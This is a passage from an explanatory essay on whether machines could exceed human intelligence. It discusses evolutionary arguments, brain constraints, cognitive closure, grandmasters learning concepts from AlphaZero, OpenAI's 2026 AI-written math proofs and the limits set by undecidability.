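Their full range, which covers cruder and more detailed models of a neuron, runs from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10^16. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would multiply the supercomputer's figure by about 10^15, barely enough to reach the bottom of the range.

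This calculation does little to weaken the first argument, because engineers can skip most of what evolution had to do. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. Much of natural selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say that savings like these could reduce the figure by five, ten or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which. Engineers may not need to imitate evolution at all, since they built aircraft and language models without doing so.

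### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

The second premise assumes that intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom show that the appearance of intelligence on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Whether human-level intelligence appears on most planets that have life, or takes so much luck that it appears on only one such planet in 10^1000, everyone who evolved and asks the question lives on a planet where it did appear. They call this an observation selection effect. Similarly, everyone in a survey of only lottery winners will report having won, whether the odds were one in two or one in ten million.

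Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are more people. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so your existence favours tails by a factor of 100. This cancels the evidence from your room number and makes heads and tails equally likely.

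On the self-indication assumption, we should be almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because there would be far more observers like us if it were easier. With the figures above, the factor in favour could be as large as 10^1000, which would overwhelm any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little, and the objection seems reasonable. On the self-sampling assumption alone, we can't infer how hard it was for intelligence to evolve just from the fact that we did. We then need evidence that observers would be more or less likely to find on their planet depending on the difficulty.

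Convergent evolution, in which separate lines of descent arrive at the same ability, is evidence of this kind. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own line of descent, but it did not have to evolve in others. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses also evolved good memories and tool use. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from us about 100 million years ago, also use tools. These cases make it much less likely that the steps from a simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use needed extraordinary luck. A sceptic can reply that these animals' brains may work in a way that could never develop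 into anything like ours, just as nobody can turn a chess program into a general thinker by improving its chess.

The evidence from these animals also has gaps. They all inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, so the luck could have come earlier, when neurons first evolved. It could also have come later, since no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. But the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so, and humans have already caused many extinctions.

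The date at which we appeared gives further evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the sun will probably make it uninhabitable in another 1.1 billion. Suppose that intelligence requires n "hard steps" in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than the whole habitable life of the planet. The chance of completing all of them within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets where intelligence does evolve, the share that get there as early as the Earth did is therefore about:

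(4.5 ÷ 5.6)ⁿ

With three hard steps, this probability is 52 per cent. With seven it is 22 per cent, close to the 21 per cent that the economist Robin Hanson found with a similar model. With a hundred it is less than one in a billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

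But even one step can be hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is rare, using an older estimate that the Earth would be habitable for about 10 billion years. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. It would be a coincidence if the usual time were close to that period, so it is probably much longer. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on the self-sampling assumption, the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

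The selection effect weakens only the first argument's claim about difficulty. Human brains exist, so human-level intelligence is physically possible, however lucky we were to get it. The effect also doesn't apply to the history of AI research, because people would have been here to observe that research whether it succeeded or failed. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom had to allow that neurons might be extraordinarily hard to design. Since then, programs built from very crude artificial neurons have learned to write software and prove theorems, which is better evidence about the difficulty for engineers than octopus intelligence is.

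### Whether evolution reached the maximum

The second argument needs a reason to think that human intelligence is not already the upper limit. Chalmers considers the objection that we are as intelligent as any system could be, or at least that no easy path leads from systems like us to more intelligent ones. He also considers the objection that greater intelligence is possible but our ability to create it ends exactly at our own level. He finds none of these suggestions very plausible in advance of any evidence, although he doesn't claim to have refuted them. Each would require a limit to fall, by coincidence, at the human level.

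Chalmers also points out that it matters how people build a human-level machine, because some methods can't easily be improved to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction is one, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in a computer may be another, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and they can usually get a learning algorithm to learn more. If people reach the human level through programming or machine learning, there is no obvious reason they would get stuck there.

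The appeal to coincidence is not enough by itself, because natural selection sometimes reaches a limit. The rods in our eyes, which we use to see in the dark, can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. We therefore need to know whether natural selection favored greater intelligence as strongly and for as long as it favored sensitivity to light, or whether something else limited intelligence first.

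Evolution probably hasn't had long enough to make humans as intelligent as possible. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) give figures for a recessive mutation that starts in one person in 10,000. If it increases reproductive success by 0.1 per cent, it takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to reach half the population. Even with a 10 per cent increase, it takes 2,300 years. People began to farm only about 12,000 years ago. If intelligence was still rising when they became clever enough to farm and then to write, it has had little time to rise further. Bostrom (2014) suggests that we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation.

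### What held the brain back

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, according to Bostrom and Sandberg. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, that is 400. If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain that was a fifth larger would need another 80 kilocalories a day, about as much as a slice of bread provides. Most people today could easily eat that much more, but a forager in a bad year would have had to find the extra food every day or take the energy from another organ. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together already use 70 per cent of the energy the body needs at rest, and in a newborn the brain alone uses 60 per cent.

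Birth sets another limit, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a wider pelvis would make it harder to walk upright. A baby can be born with a smaller head and grow more afterwards, but it then needs a longer childhood, which was much more dangerous for our ancestors than it is now. Caesarean sections and reliable food have relaxed these limits, but too recently for humans to have evolved in response.

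Doubling the number of neurons in a brain quadruples the number of pairs that might need a connection, so a larger brain has to use a larger share of its volume for wiring or connect each neuron to a smaller share of the others. Nerve fibres carry signals at speeds from about 1 to 120 metres a second, and the thicker, faster ones take up more room. Light in an optical cable travels at about 200 million metres a second, so a signal could cross a computer the size of a large building in less time than it takes to cross a brain.

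Natural selection also favours greater intelligence only when it leads to more descendants, and often it doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom note that where animals usually die young, they have little time to benefit from being good at learning. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. It would be odd if brains that evolved under those conditions had reached the highest possible mathematical ability.

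A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the brain has to use little enough energy for people to survive famines. These constraints explain why natural selection could have stopped well below the maximum possible intelligence, whereas no similar constraint kept the rods in our eyes from detecting a single photon. Machines don't have these constraints. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a machine that used a thousand times as much would need only about as much power as ten electric heaters.

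### A test for improvements on nature

The human body is so complicated that attempts to improve it often fail, and this can make people doubt that any easy improvement exists. Bostrom and Sandberg think the doubt is partly justified, and they turn it into a test. If a change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They accept three answers:

- **Changed trade-offs.** The change used to cost more than it was worth, but conditions are different now. For example, storing a lot of fat was useful when food was often scarce.
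- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Natural selection could not have made the change, or has not had time. No animal could grow silicon chips in its head, however useful they might be.
- **Differing values.** The change is good by our standards but does not leave more descendants. Contraception is the clearest example.

If none of these answers applies, they say we should suspect a hidden cost.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe 2021), a revised version of the earlier chapter, applies the test to a treatment that would make an infant's brain grow for slightly longer. The treatment passes because the extra food and longer childhood are much easier to provide than they used to be. A drug that lets people sleep less is more doubtful. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less, but sleep also has other functions that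 scientists don't fully understand. Passing the test removes one general reason for distrusting a treatment, but doesn't show that the treatment is safe.

Memory is a harder case than brain size. In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues gave mice more of one type of brain receptor, and the mice learned and remembered better. If such a small change is enough, it is strange that mice haven't already evolved it. One possible answer is that forgetting is useful. The psychologist Alexander Luria described Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits. Shereshevskii had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression, which made the same person look different each time. One case isn't enough to conclude that better memory always causes this problem, but it suggests why natural selection might not favour remembering everything.

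Experiments with drugs also suggest that more of a mental ability isn't always better. In 2005, Delia Randall and colleagues found that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved test performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. In 2009, Martha Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamine and asked them to find the word that connects several others. The drug helped people who had done badly without it and slightly worsened the performance of those who had done well. Solving such a puzzle takes both concentration and a willingness to abandon a word that isn't working, and the drug may make people concentrate too much.

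A trade-off can be mistaken for a maximum. Suppose a brain divides one unit of energy between memory and attention, and the level of each is the square root of the energy it gets. With half a unit each, both reach 0.71. If memory gets 0.7 and attention 0.3, memory rises by 0.13 but attention falls by 0.16, so the total is lower. Every other unequal split also lowers the total, so the brain seems impossible to improve. But this trade-off applies only when the energy supply is fixed. If the brain has one and a half units to divide equally, both abilities rise to 0.87.

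### Trade-offs that a machine would share

A critic can reply that some trade-offs come from the problems themselves, not from energy or birth, so any mind would face them. Suppose that berries get slower to pick as a bush empties, so that someone gets a share of 1 − e^(−0.6t) of the fruit in t minutes, and that it takes five minutes to walk to the next bush. The best time to leave each bush is after about 2.9 minutes, which gives 0.104 bushes' worth of berries a minute, compared with 0.075 for leaving after one minute and 0.067 for leaving after ten. A scientist deciding whether to give up on an idea has the same problem, and so does a program searching for a proof.

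The critic is right that no mind can be both as persistent and as ready to move on as possible, but this trade-off doesn't make the human level the maximum. A robot that picked and walked ten times as fast would still have to decide when to leave, and if it decided well it would collect ten times as many berries. A machine can likewise avoid Shereshevskii's problem by keeping a complete record in one place and a summary in another, as a person does with a diary, and looking up details only when it needs them.

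Some trade-offs remain even with unlimited speed. A preference for simple hypotheses, for example, helps a learner in a simple world but not in a complicated one. Such trade-offs are a good reason to doubt that any mind could be best at everything. But to show that people are the best possible compromise, a critic would have to name a trade-off that we already handle as well as anything could, and show that it affects most of what we call intelligence.

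### Local peaks

A design is at a local peak if every small change makes it worse, although a large change might make it better. Bostrom and Sandberg say the human appendix may be an example. It often becomes infected, and our ancestors might have been better off without it. But a small appendix becomes infected more easily than a large one, so natural selection can't remove it gradually.

Brains could be stuck in the same way. Suppose an animal with a certain brain design has ten offspring on average. One mutation would reduce this to seven and another to eight, but both together would raise it to fifteen. Natural selection tends to eliminate each mutation before the two can combine. If each appears in one birth in ten million, both appear together by chance in only one birth in 10^14, and roughly a thousandth that many people have ever lived.

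An engineer who understood the design could make both changes at once. Bostrom and colleagues stress this advantage of planning, since a planner can start from the goal and work back to the changes it requires. The objection is therefore stronger against improving people by small steps than against building machines, which don't have to start from a human brain. It also doesn't support the claim that we are the most intelligent beings possible, since there may be peaks higher than a local one.

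Engineers can also get stuck on local peaks, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge. A company may keep making small improvements to a familiar kind of program because any new kind would be worse for the first few years. This could delay greater intelligence for a long time. But engineers can try several approaches at once and return to one they abandoned, so it would be surprising if they all got stuck permanently, and exactly at the human level. Programs have already passed that level in some fields, such as chess, where the best ones beat the people who wrote them.

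### Social ceilings

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 essay in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Miles argues that evolved intelligence has two ceilings. The lower one comes from life in groups, because cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, and cheating breaks up large groups. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, while the cleverer chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Advanced language and learning need far more cooperation than these groups have, so most species never come close to developing them.

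In Miles's account, people broke through the lower ceiling when their brains became complex enough for shared ideas to hold strangers together. But he thinks culture then took over from natural selection, so people stopped evolving to be cleverer, and this produced the upper ceiling. He expects intelligence that evolved anywhere else to stop at the same point, so aliens would have an average IQ of about 100, however advanced their technology.

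The figure for aliens means little, since 100 is the average by definition. It is also doubtful that culture stops natural selection. After some peoples began to keep cattle, natural selection spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, so culture changed what natural selection favoured. This example concerns digestion rather than intelligence, but Miles would still need evidence that cleverer people stopped leaving more descendants, and that this would happen at the same level of intelligence on every planet.

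But if Miles is right, his argument strengthens the case for greater intelligence in machines. He claims only that we are as intelligent as anything can become "naturally". If evolution stopped because culture had taken over, it did not stop for lack of possible improvements. Engineers can select programs for intelligence directly, whether or not those programs have traits that would help an organism reproduce or live peacefully with others. Miles worries about advanced AI, mainly because he thinks machines developed by something like evolution would lack compassion.

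### How much room there is

The constraints on the human brain make it very unlikely that human biology allows the greatest possible intelligence, but they don't show how much greater intelligence could be. For example, it is hard to tell how much a larger brain would help. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and mental ability in people, and Bostrom and colleagues later give 0.4. If one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score about five or six points higher. Even some of this small difference may have other causes, such as better food in childhood, which could improve both brain growth and test scores.

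It would be a mistake to extrapolate those few points to a brain the size of a house, because nobody has measured such a brain and the gain from each increase in size might shrink to almost nothing. Nor can we calculate how much greater intelligence could be by adding up the constraints. We know that a machine can have a thousand times the brain's supply of energy, but not how much more intelligent the extra energy would make it. What we know about evolution is compatible with the best possible mind being only slightly more intelligent than Einstein, or as far above him as he is above a mouse.

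## Asking whether there are things people could never understand

The constraints on the human brain leave room for greater intelligence, but they don't show what a more intelligent mind would be like. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three ways to exceed a human mind. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any person or existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, in the way that a person thinks better than a chimpanzee no matter how much time the chimpanzee has.

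Faster thinking or more thinkers would change only how much thinking gets done, so a person who lived long enough, or enough people working together, could in principle do the same thinking. About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic kinds of symmetry, in tens of thousands of pages over several decades. Perhaps nobody has read the whole proof, but somebody understood each page. Only better thinking, rather than more of it, raises the possibility of a thought that no human could have with any amount of time or help.

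A machine could be superintelligent without having thoughts that people could never understand. If it did a thousand years' work every day, it would far exceed us even if people could eventually follow all of that work. But if there are such thoughts, we might be unable to learn some of what the machine knew, however patiently it taught us.

The question is much older than computers. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that higher angels understand the world through fewer and more general ideas than lower ones, much as a quick student grasps from one principle what a slow student needs explained case by case. John Locke thought creatures elsewhere in the universe might have senses and faculties that we lack, and that we might know as little of those faculties as a worm shut in a drawer knows of the human mind. Immanuel Kant held that human understanding depends on the senses for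 its objects. He contrasted human understanding with an intellect that would know things directly, without senses, though he thought we can't tell whether such an intellect is possible.

### The case for cognitive closure

Modern arguments start from the fact that the human brain evolved. Nobody expects a spider to be able to discover the correct scientific theories, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people are probably in a similar position. He reasoned that any mind with built-in limits on its concepts will be unable to think some thoughts, and that nobody had explained how people acquire concepts without assuming such limits. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people haven't solved but could, from mysteries, which they could never solve.

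In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of that property. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, criticise McGinn's use of the idea but set out three requirements for it. First, the obstacle has to lie in the mind. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because a cleverer creature in our position couldn't observe it either. Second, the obstacle has to be one of principle, which rules out questions we will never answer only because we lack the time or money. Third, it has to be complete, so that no true theory of the property is within our reach.

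McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experiences, but that we can't form a concept of that property. In his view, we understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and experiences don't seem to be built out of neurons in this way. He gives similar explanations for our trouble with free will, the self and meaning. None of these problems has to be difficult for every mind, and one that forms concepts differently might find the answer about consciousness easy.

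The comparison with spiders gives some reason to think there are things people could never understand. But spiders can't wonder about electrons, while we can ask how the brain produces experience, so we seem to have some of the concepts needed for an answer. Being able to ask a question still doesn't show that we could understand the answer, since a small child can ask why the sky is blue years before she can follow the explanation. The lack of progress on these questions is also only weak evidence that people could never answer them, because we would expect the same if philosophers had asked them badly.

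A truth that people could never understand may also be beyond any other thinker. Walker, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, imagines that the correct theory of the universe needs 10^54 separate starting conditions, each of which takes at least 10^54 bits to describe. No human could think of this theory. But writing it down would take at least 10^108 bits, and the observable universe could store only about 10^80 at one bit per atom. The example shows that some truths might be beyond us, but not that a more intelligent machine could understand them. The same goes for problems that no machine can solve.

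The philosopher Thomas Nagel offered a more useful example in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined a world where nobody ever passes a mental age of nine. The people there can talk, count and look after themselves, but they can't understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. One of them might argue that it makes no sense to wonder about truths they could never grasp, because nobody can say what such a truth would be. That person would be wrong, since general relativity is just as true in their world as in ours. Nagel suggests that there could be beings who understand things we never could, just as we understand things these people can't.

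The example shows that we can't rule out such truths merely because we can't state one. But Nagel stipulates the nine-year-olds' limit, so the example doesn't show that we have a similar one.

### Translation in one direction

Nagel was arguing partly against the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* attacked the idea of a completely foreign way of thinking. Davidson connects ways of thinking, or conceptual schemes, with languages. In his view, two groups have different schemes only if neither can translate what the other says. But he argues that we can recognise noises as a language only if we can interpret a good deal of them.

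Davidson argues that the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense, and neither does the idea of a wholly foreign scheme of thought. Suppose a stranger says "kova" whenever it rains. We take the word to mean rain because we assume that she notices the rain and says what she believes. If we could never connect any of her sounds with anything she was likely to believe, we would have no reason to think she was speaking.

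Even if this is right, it doesn't affect most of the case for superior minds. Walker points out that translation can work in one direction and fail in the other, a possibility that Davidson mentions in passing and sets aside. An adult can put everything a five-year-old says into adult language, but the five-year-old can't translate an adult's lecture on tax law. A superintelligent machine might likewise translate everything we say while we could translate only some of what it says. We would know it had a language because we could follow part of what it said, such as its remarks about the weather.

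Davidson's defenders could reply that the five-year-old will learn the missing words, and that we could learn the machine's words too. This reply works for ordinary children, but Nagel's nine-year-olds will never learn the words they lack. So the disagreement is about whether human learning has a limit, which facts about translation can't settle.

Walker also suggests that a superior mind might not use a language at all. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and other vervets respond by climbing a tree, looking up or searching the grass. These calls carry information but don't amount to a language. A superior mind might use what Walker calls a hyperlanguage, which would be to human language what human language is to the monkeys' calls.

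There may be things people could never understand, just as there are things monkeys can't, but the only support for this is the analogy with monkeys, which has a weakness. A monkey has a short list of calls, whereas people can combine words into an unlimited number of new sentences. It is hard to say what a third stage would add to that. Some thinkers believe there is no third stage, because people have already reached a level where they can understand anything.

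### From universal computation to universal understanding

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that we can understand anything that anyone can explain. A faster mind with a larger memory could understand things sooner, but in his view we lack only time and memory, and computers can supply more of both.

Part of the appeal of this view comes from a discovery about computers. In 1936 Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do what this machine does. That suggests the following argument:

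1. Whatever a superintelligent mind does when it thinks, it is carrying out a computation.
2. A person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation.
3. So a person with enough time and paper could carry out any superintelligent thinking.
4. So a person with enough time and paper could understand anything that a superintelligent mind understands.

The fourth statement doesn't follow from the third, so the argument fails even if we accept the first premise, which some philosophers would reject. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, counters lie on a grid. At each turn, a counter stays if it has two or three neighbours and otherwise disappears, and a new one appears on any empty square with exactly three neighbours. Given the right starting pattern and a large enough grid, these rules can carry out any computation.

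One of Nagel's nine-year-olds could learn the rules in a few minutes. If we arranged the counters to run a program that reasons about general relativity, the child could move them correctly for as long as necessary and still understand nothing about gravity. Searle's man in the Chinese room was in the same position. It doesn't matter here whether the child and the counters together understand relativity, because we want to know what the child can understand.

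A supporter of Deutsch can say that understanding requires running the right program in one's own head, and that moving counters isn't enough. But then we need a reason to think that a human brain can run every such program. A computer can, within the limits of its memory, because its designers built it to load any program. Nobody has shown that a brain can reorganise itself to run any program.

Deutsch can also appeal to our record of explaining things our ancestors never needed to know about, such as what happens inside stars and atoms. This record is good evidence that human understanding reaches far beyond the problems our brains evolved to solve. It is weaker evidence that our understanding has no limit. People can't try and fail to understand truths that nobody can even think of, so the record would look just as encouraging if there were many such truths.

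A lack of time alone could also be a serious limit. A computer that takes 10^18 steps a second completes 3.6 × 10^21 steps in an hour. A person who took one step a second would need about 10^14 years to repeat them, or roughly 8,000 times the age of the universe. If following a machine's reasoning took that long, it would matter little in practice whether Deutsch was right.

### Correct theories that nobody can grasp

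Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "understand". In one sense, people understand something if they have a true theory of it, meaning a connected set of accurate beliefs. In another sense, they understand a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them. A student can have a perfect grasp of Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, although the theory is false. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to describe how particles behave even if the idea that a particle could be in two places at once makes no intuitive sense to them.

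McGinn claims that we could never produce a true theory of how the brain causes consciousness. According to Vlerick and Boudry, his arguments show at most that such a theory would never make intuitive sense to us. McGinn describes bewilderment, spinning heads and bizarre suggestions, but says little about neurons or brain research. Physicists arrived at quantum mechanics despite similar bewilderment. What people find intelligible can also change. The ideas that the earth moves and that invisible organisms cause disease once seemed absurd.

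This is a strong objection to McGinn's argument, but it doesn't refute his conclusion, and Vlerick and Boudry say they haven't shown that the human mind is free of closure. They also require anyone who wants to establish closure to show that no possible future science could solve the problem. That standard is very high, and we could be closed to something without ever being able to meet it.

Their distinction makes tools important. Few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but the answer isn't beyond human knowledge, because we can work it out on paper. Equations, telescopes and computers similarly let us represent facts that an unaided brain couldn't handle. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) denies that our biological limits are enough to close a question to us.

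But the more of the work a tool does, the less its success counts as ours. A physicist with a notebook still does the physics. If a machine contained the true theory of consciousness and answered every question about it correctly, but nobody could follow the theory, it would be odd to say that people had discovered it. So we can ask whether there is anything people could never find out by any means, and whether there is anything they could never understand for themselves. With tools, it is more likely that people could find out everything than that they could understand everything.

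### Better philosophers

Walker proposes to test these limits by creating minds that might not have them. He thinks philosophers have traditionally aimed at a complete account of reality and that people may not be clever enough to produce one. Some philosophers deny that this aim is beyond us, others recommend easier aims, and Nagel recommends carrying on even though we won't fully succeed. Walker adds the option of making better philosophers by genetic engineering, selective breeding or building computers.

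Walker hypothesises that a primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,300 for ours, would exceed us in intelligence by as much as we exceed chimpanzees. He estimates that an ape of our size would have a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres. Each step would therefore add about 900 cubic centimetres, but the step from ape to human more than triples the volume, while the next increases it by less than 70 per cent. Walker himself says that we can only rank species by intelligence, not measure the distances between them.

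The general proposal doesn't depend on those figures, and it has the advantage of turning an old philosophical dispute into something people could investigate. But it faces serious moral objections, particularly if the new philosophers began life as engineered human embryos. Walker mentions these objections but doesn't try to answer them.

Suppose the new philosophers announced that they had solved the problem of free will, and that no human could follow their solution. We couldn't tell whether they had understood something we can't or had made a mistake we can't detect. Their success in other subjects would give us some reason to trust them, but brilliant physicists have often been wrong about philosophy. Judging them would be easier in a game, where we can test whether a superior player has something to teach, or in a subject where we can check an answer without understanding how anyone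 found it.

### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between its internal representations and concepts that human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for concepts that human players didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, including former and current world champions.

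When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it considered and rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version did better on new ones. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, because AlphaZero's games didn't account for them consistently better than human games did, which left fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

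In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king. Several moves later, this made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to trade its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad exchange.

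Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

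Together they improved from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues 2023), describes one of the failures. The concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the concept, but rejected its move in a later one.

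The study had a very small sample and no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. They think this is less likely with players this strong, who look for such moves all the time.

The results suggest that at least some of what a superhuman player knows is within human reach. They can't show that all of it is, because Schut and colleagues chose concepts that they had already been able to teach to a machine. Many of the rejected patterns were probably useless or applied to only one position, but some may have been good ideas that nobody could learn from a few examples. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because the grandmasters already knew the rules and aim of the game and didn't have to acquire an entirely new kind of concept.

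### Proofs that arrived before anyone understood them

In mathematics, we can check an answer without understanding it. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is 8,633 without knowing how to find the factors of a large number. Likewise, a computer can check a whole proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, even if no person could understand it, because each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

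OpenAI gave an unreleased AI model about 4,000 mathematical problems, and on 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts the model had written. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results, and that the average result took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Mathematicians have to read the arguments for the rest to know whether they are right.

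Even a successful check in Lean leaves some work for people. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written paper. Hansen believes that the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The computer had confirmed that a conclusion followed, but people still had to work out which argument it had checked. People also have to check that the conclusion in Lean is the one they wanted, so they need to understand the question even if they don't understand the proof.

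To show that these manuscripts are the work of a mind of higher quality, we would need evidence that people couldn't have found or followed the proofs even with much more time. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the October results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt, while a large swarm of agents had worked on Navier–Stokes. So the October results are not mainly due to using many agents. They could still be due to speed, since a computer can try a great many approaches in three hours.

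Hindustan Times describes recent papers from AI companies as almost impenetrable to human minds, but the papers were only months old at the time, and even proofs written by people can take years to understand. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, in 2002 and 2003, and experts needed about three years to conclude that it was complete. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that a group of mathematicians who advise AI companies called OpenAI's release only the start of a process and said that people still needed time to understand the work.

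Some mathematicians think that proofs without understanding miss the point of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics and called for a science centred on human understanding. A checked proof may satisfy engineers who only need to know whether a formula is correct, but someone who wants to know why it is correct gains very little from a proof that nobody can follow.

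The chess study suggests a way to test whether people can understand a particular proof. Mathematicians could study the proof, with machines to explain it and answer questions, and then try to use its central idea on a new problem. Success would show that people can understand at least that proof. If the best mathematicians still failed after decades of trying, while machines with no more computing time used the idea easily, this would be some evidence of a real difference in quality.

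## Finding the limits that bind any intelligence

However intelligent a machine becomes, it will never find a whole number that is both odd and even. Logic and physics also set many less obvious limits, and critics often cite these limits against the claim that machines will far exceed people. But a limit on every possible mind counts against that claim only if it lies near the human level. Otherwise, a critic has to show that the limit restricts machines but not people.

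### Questions that no single method can settle

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program, H, could do this. We could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code, then runs for ever if H's output is "stops" and stops if H's output is "runs for ever". H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

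Mathematicians call a problem like this undecidable, meaning no single method gives the right answer in every case. Individual cases may still be solvable. For example, a short program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. Nobody knows whether it would stop, but Turing's theorem doesn't rule out a mathematician or a machine finding out.

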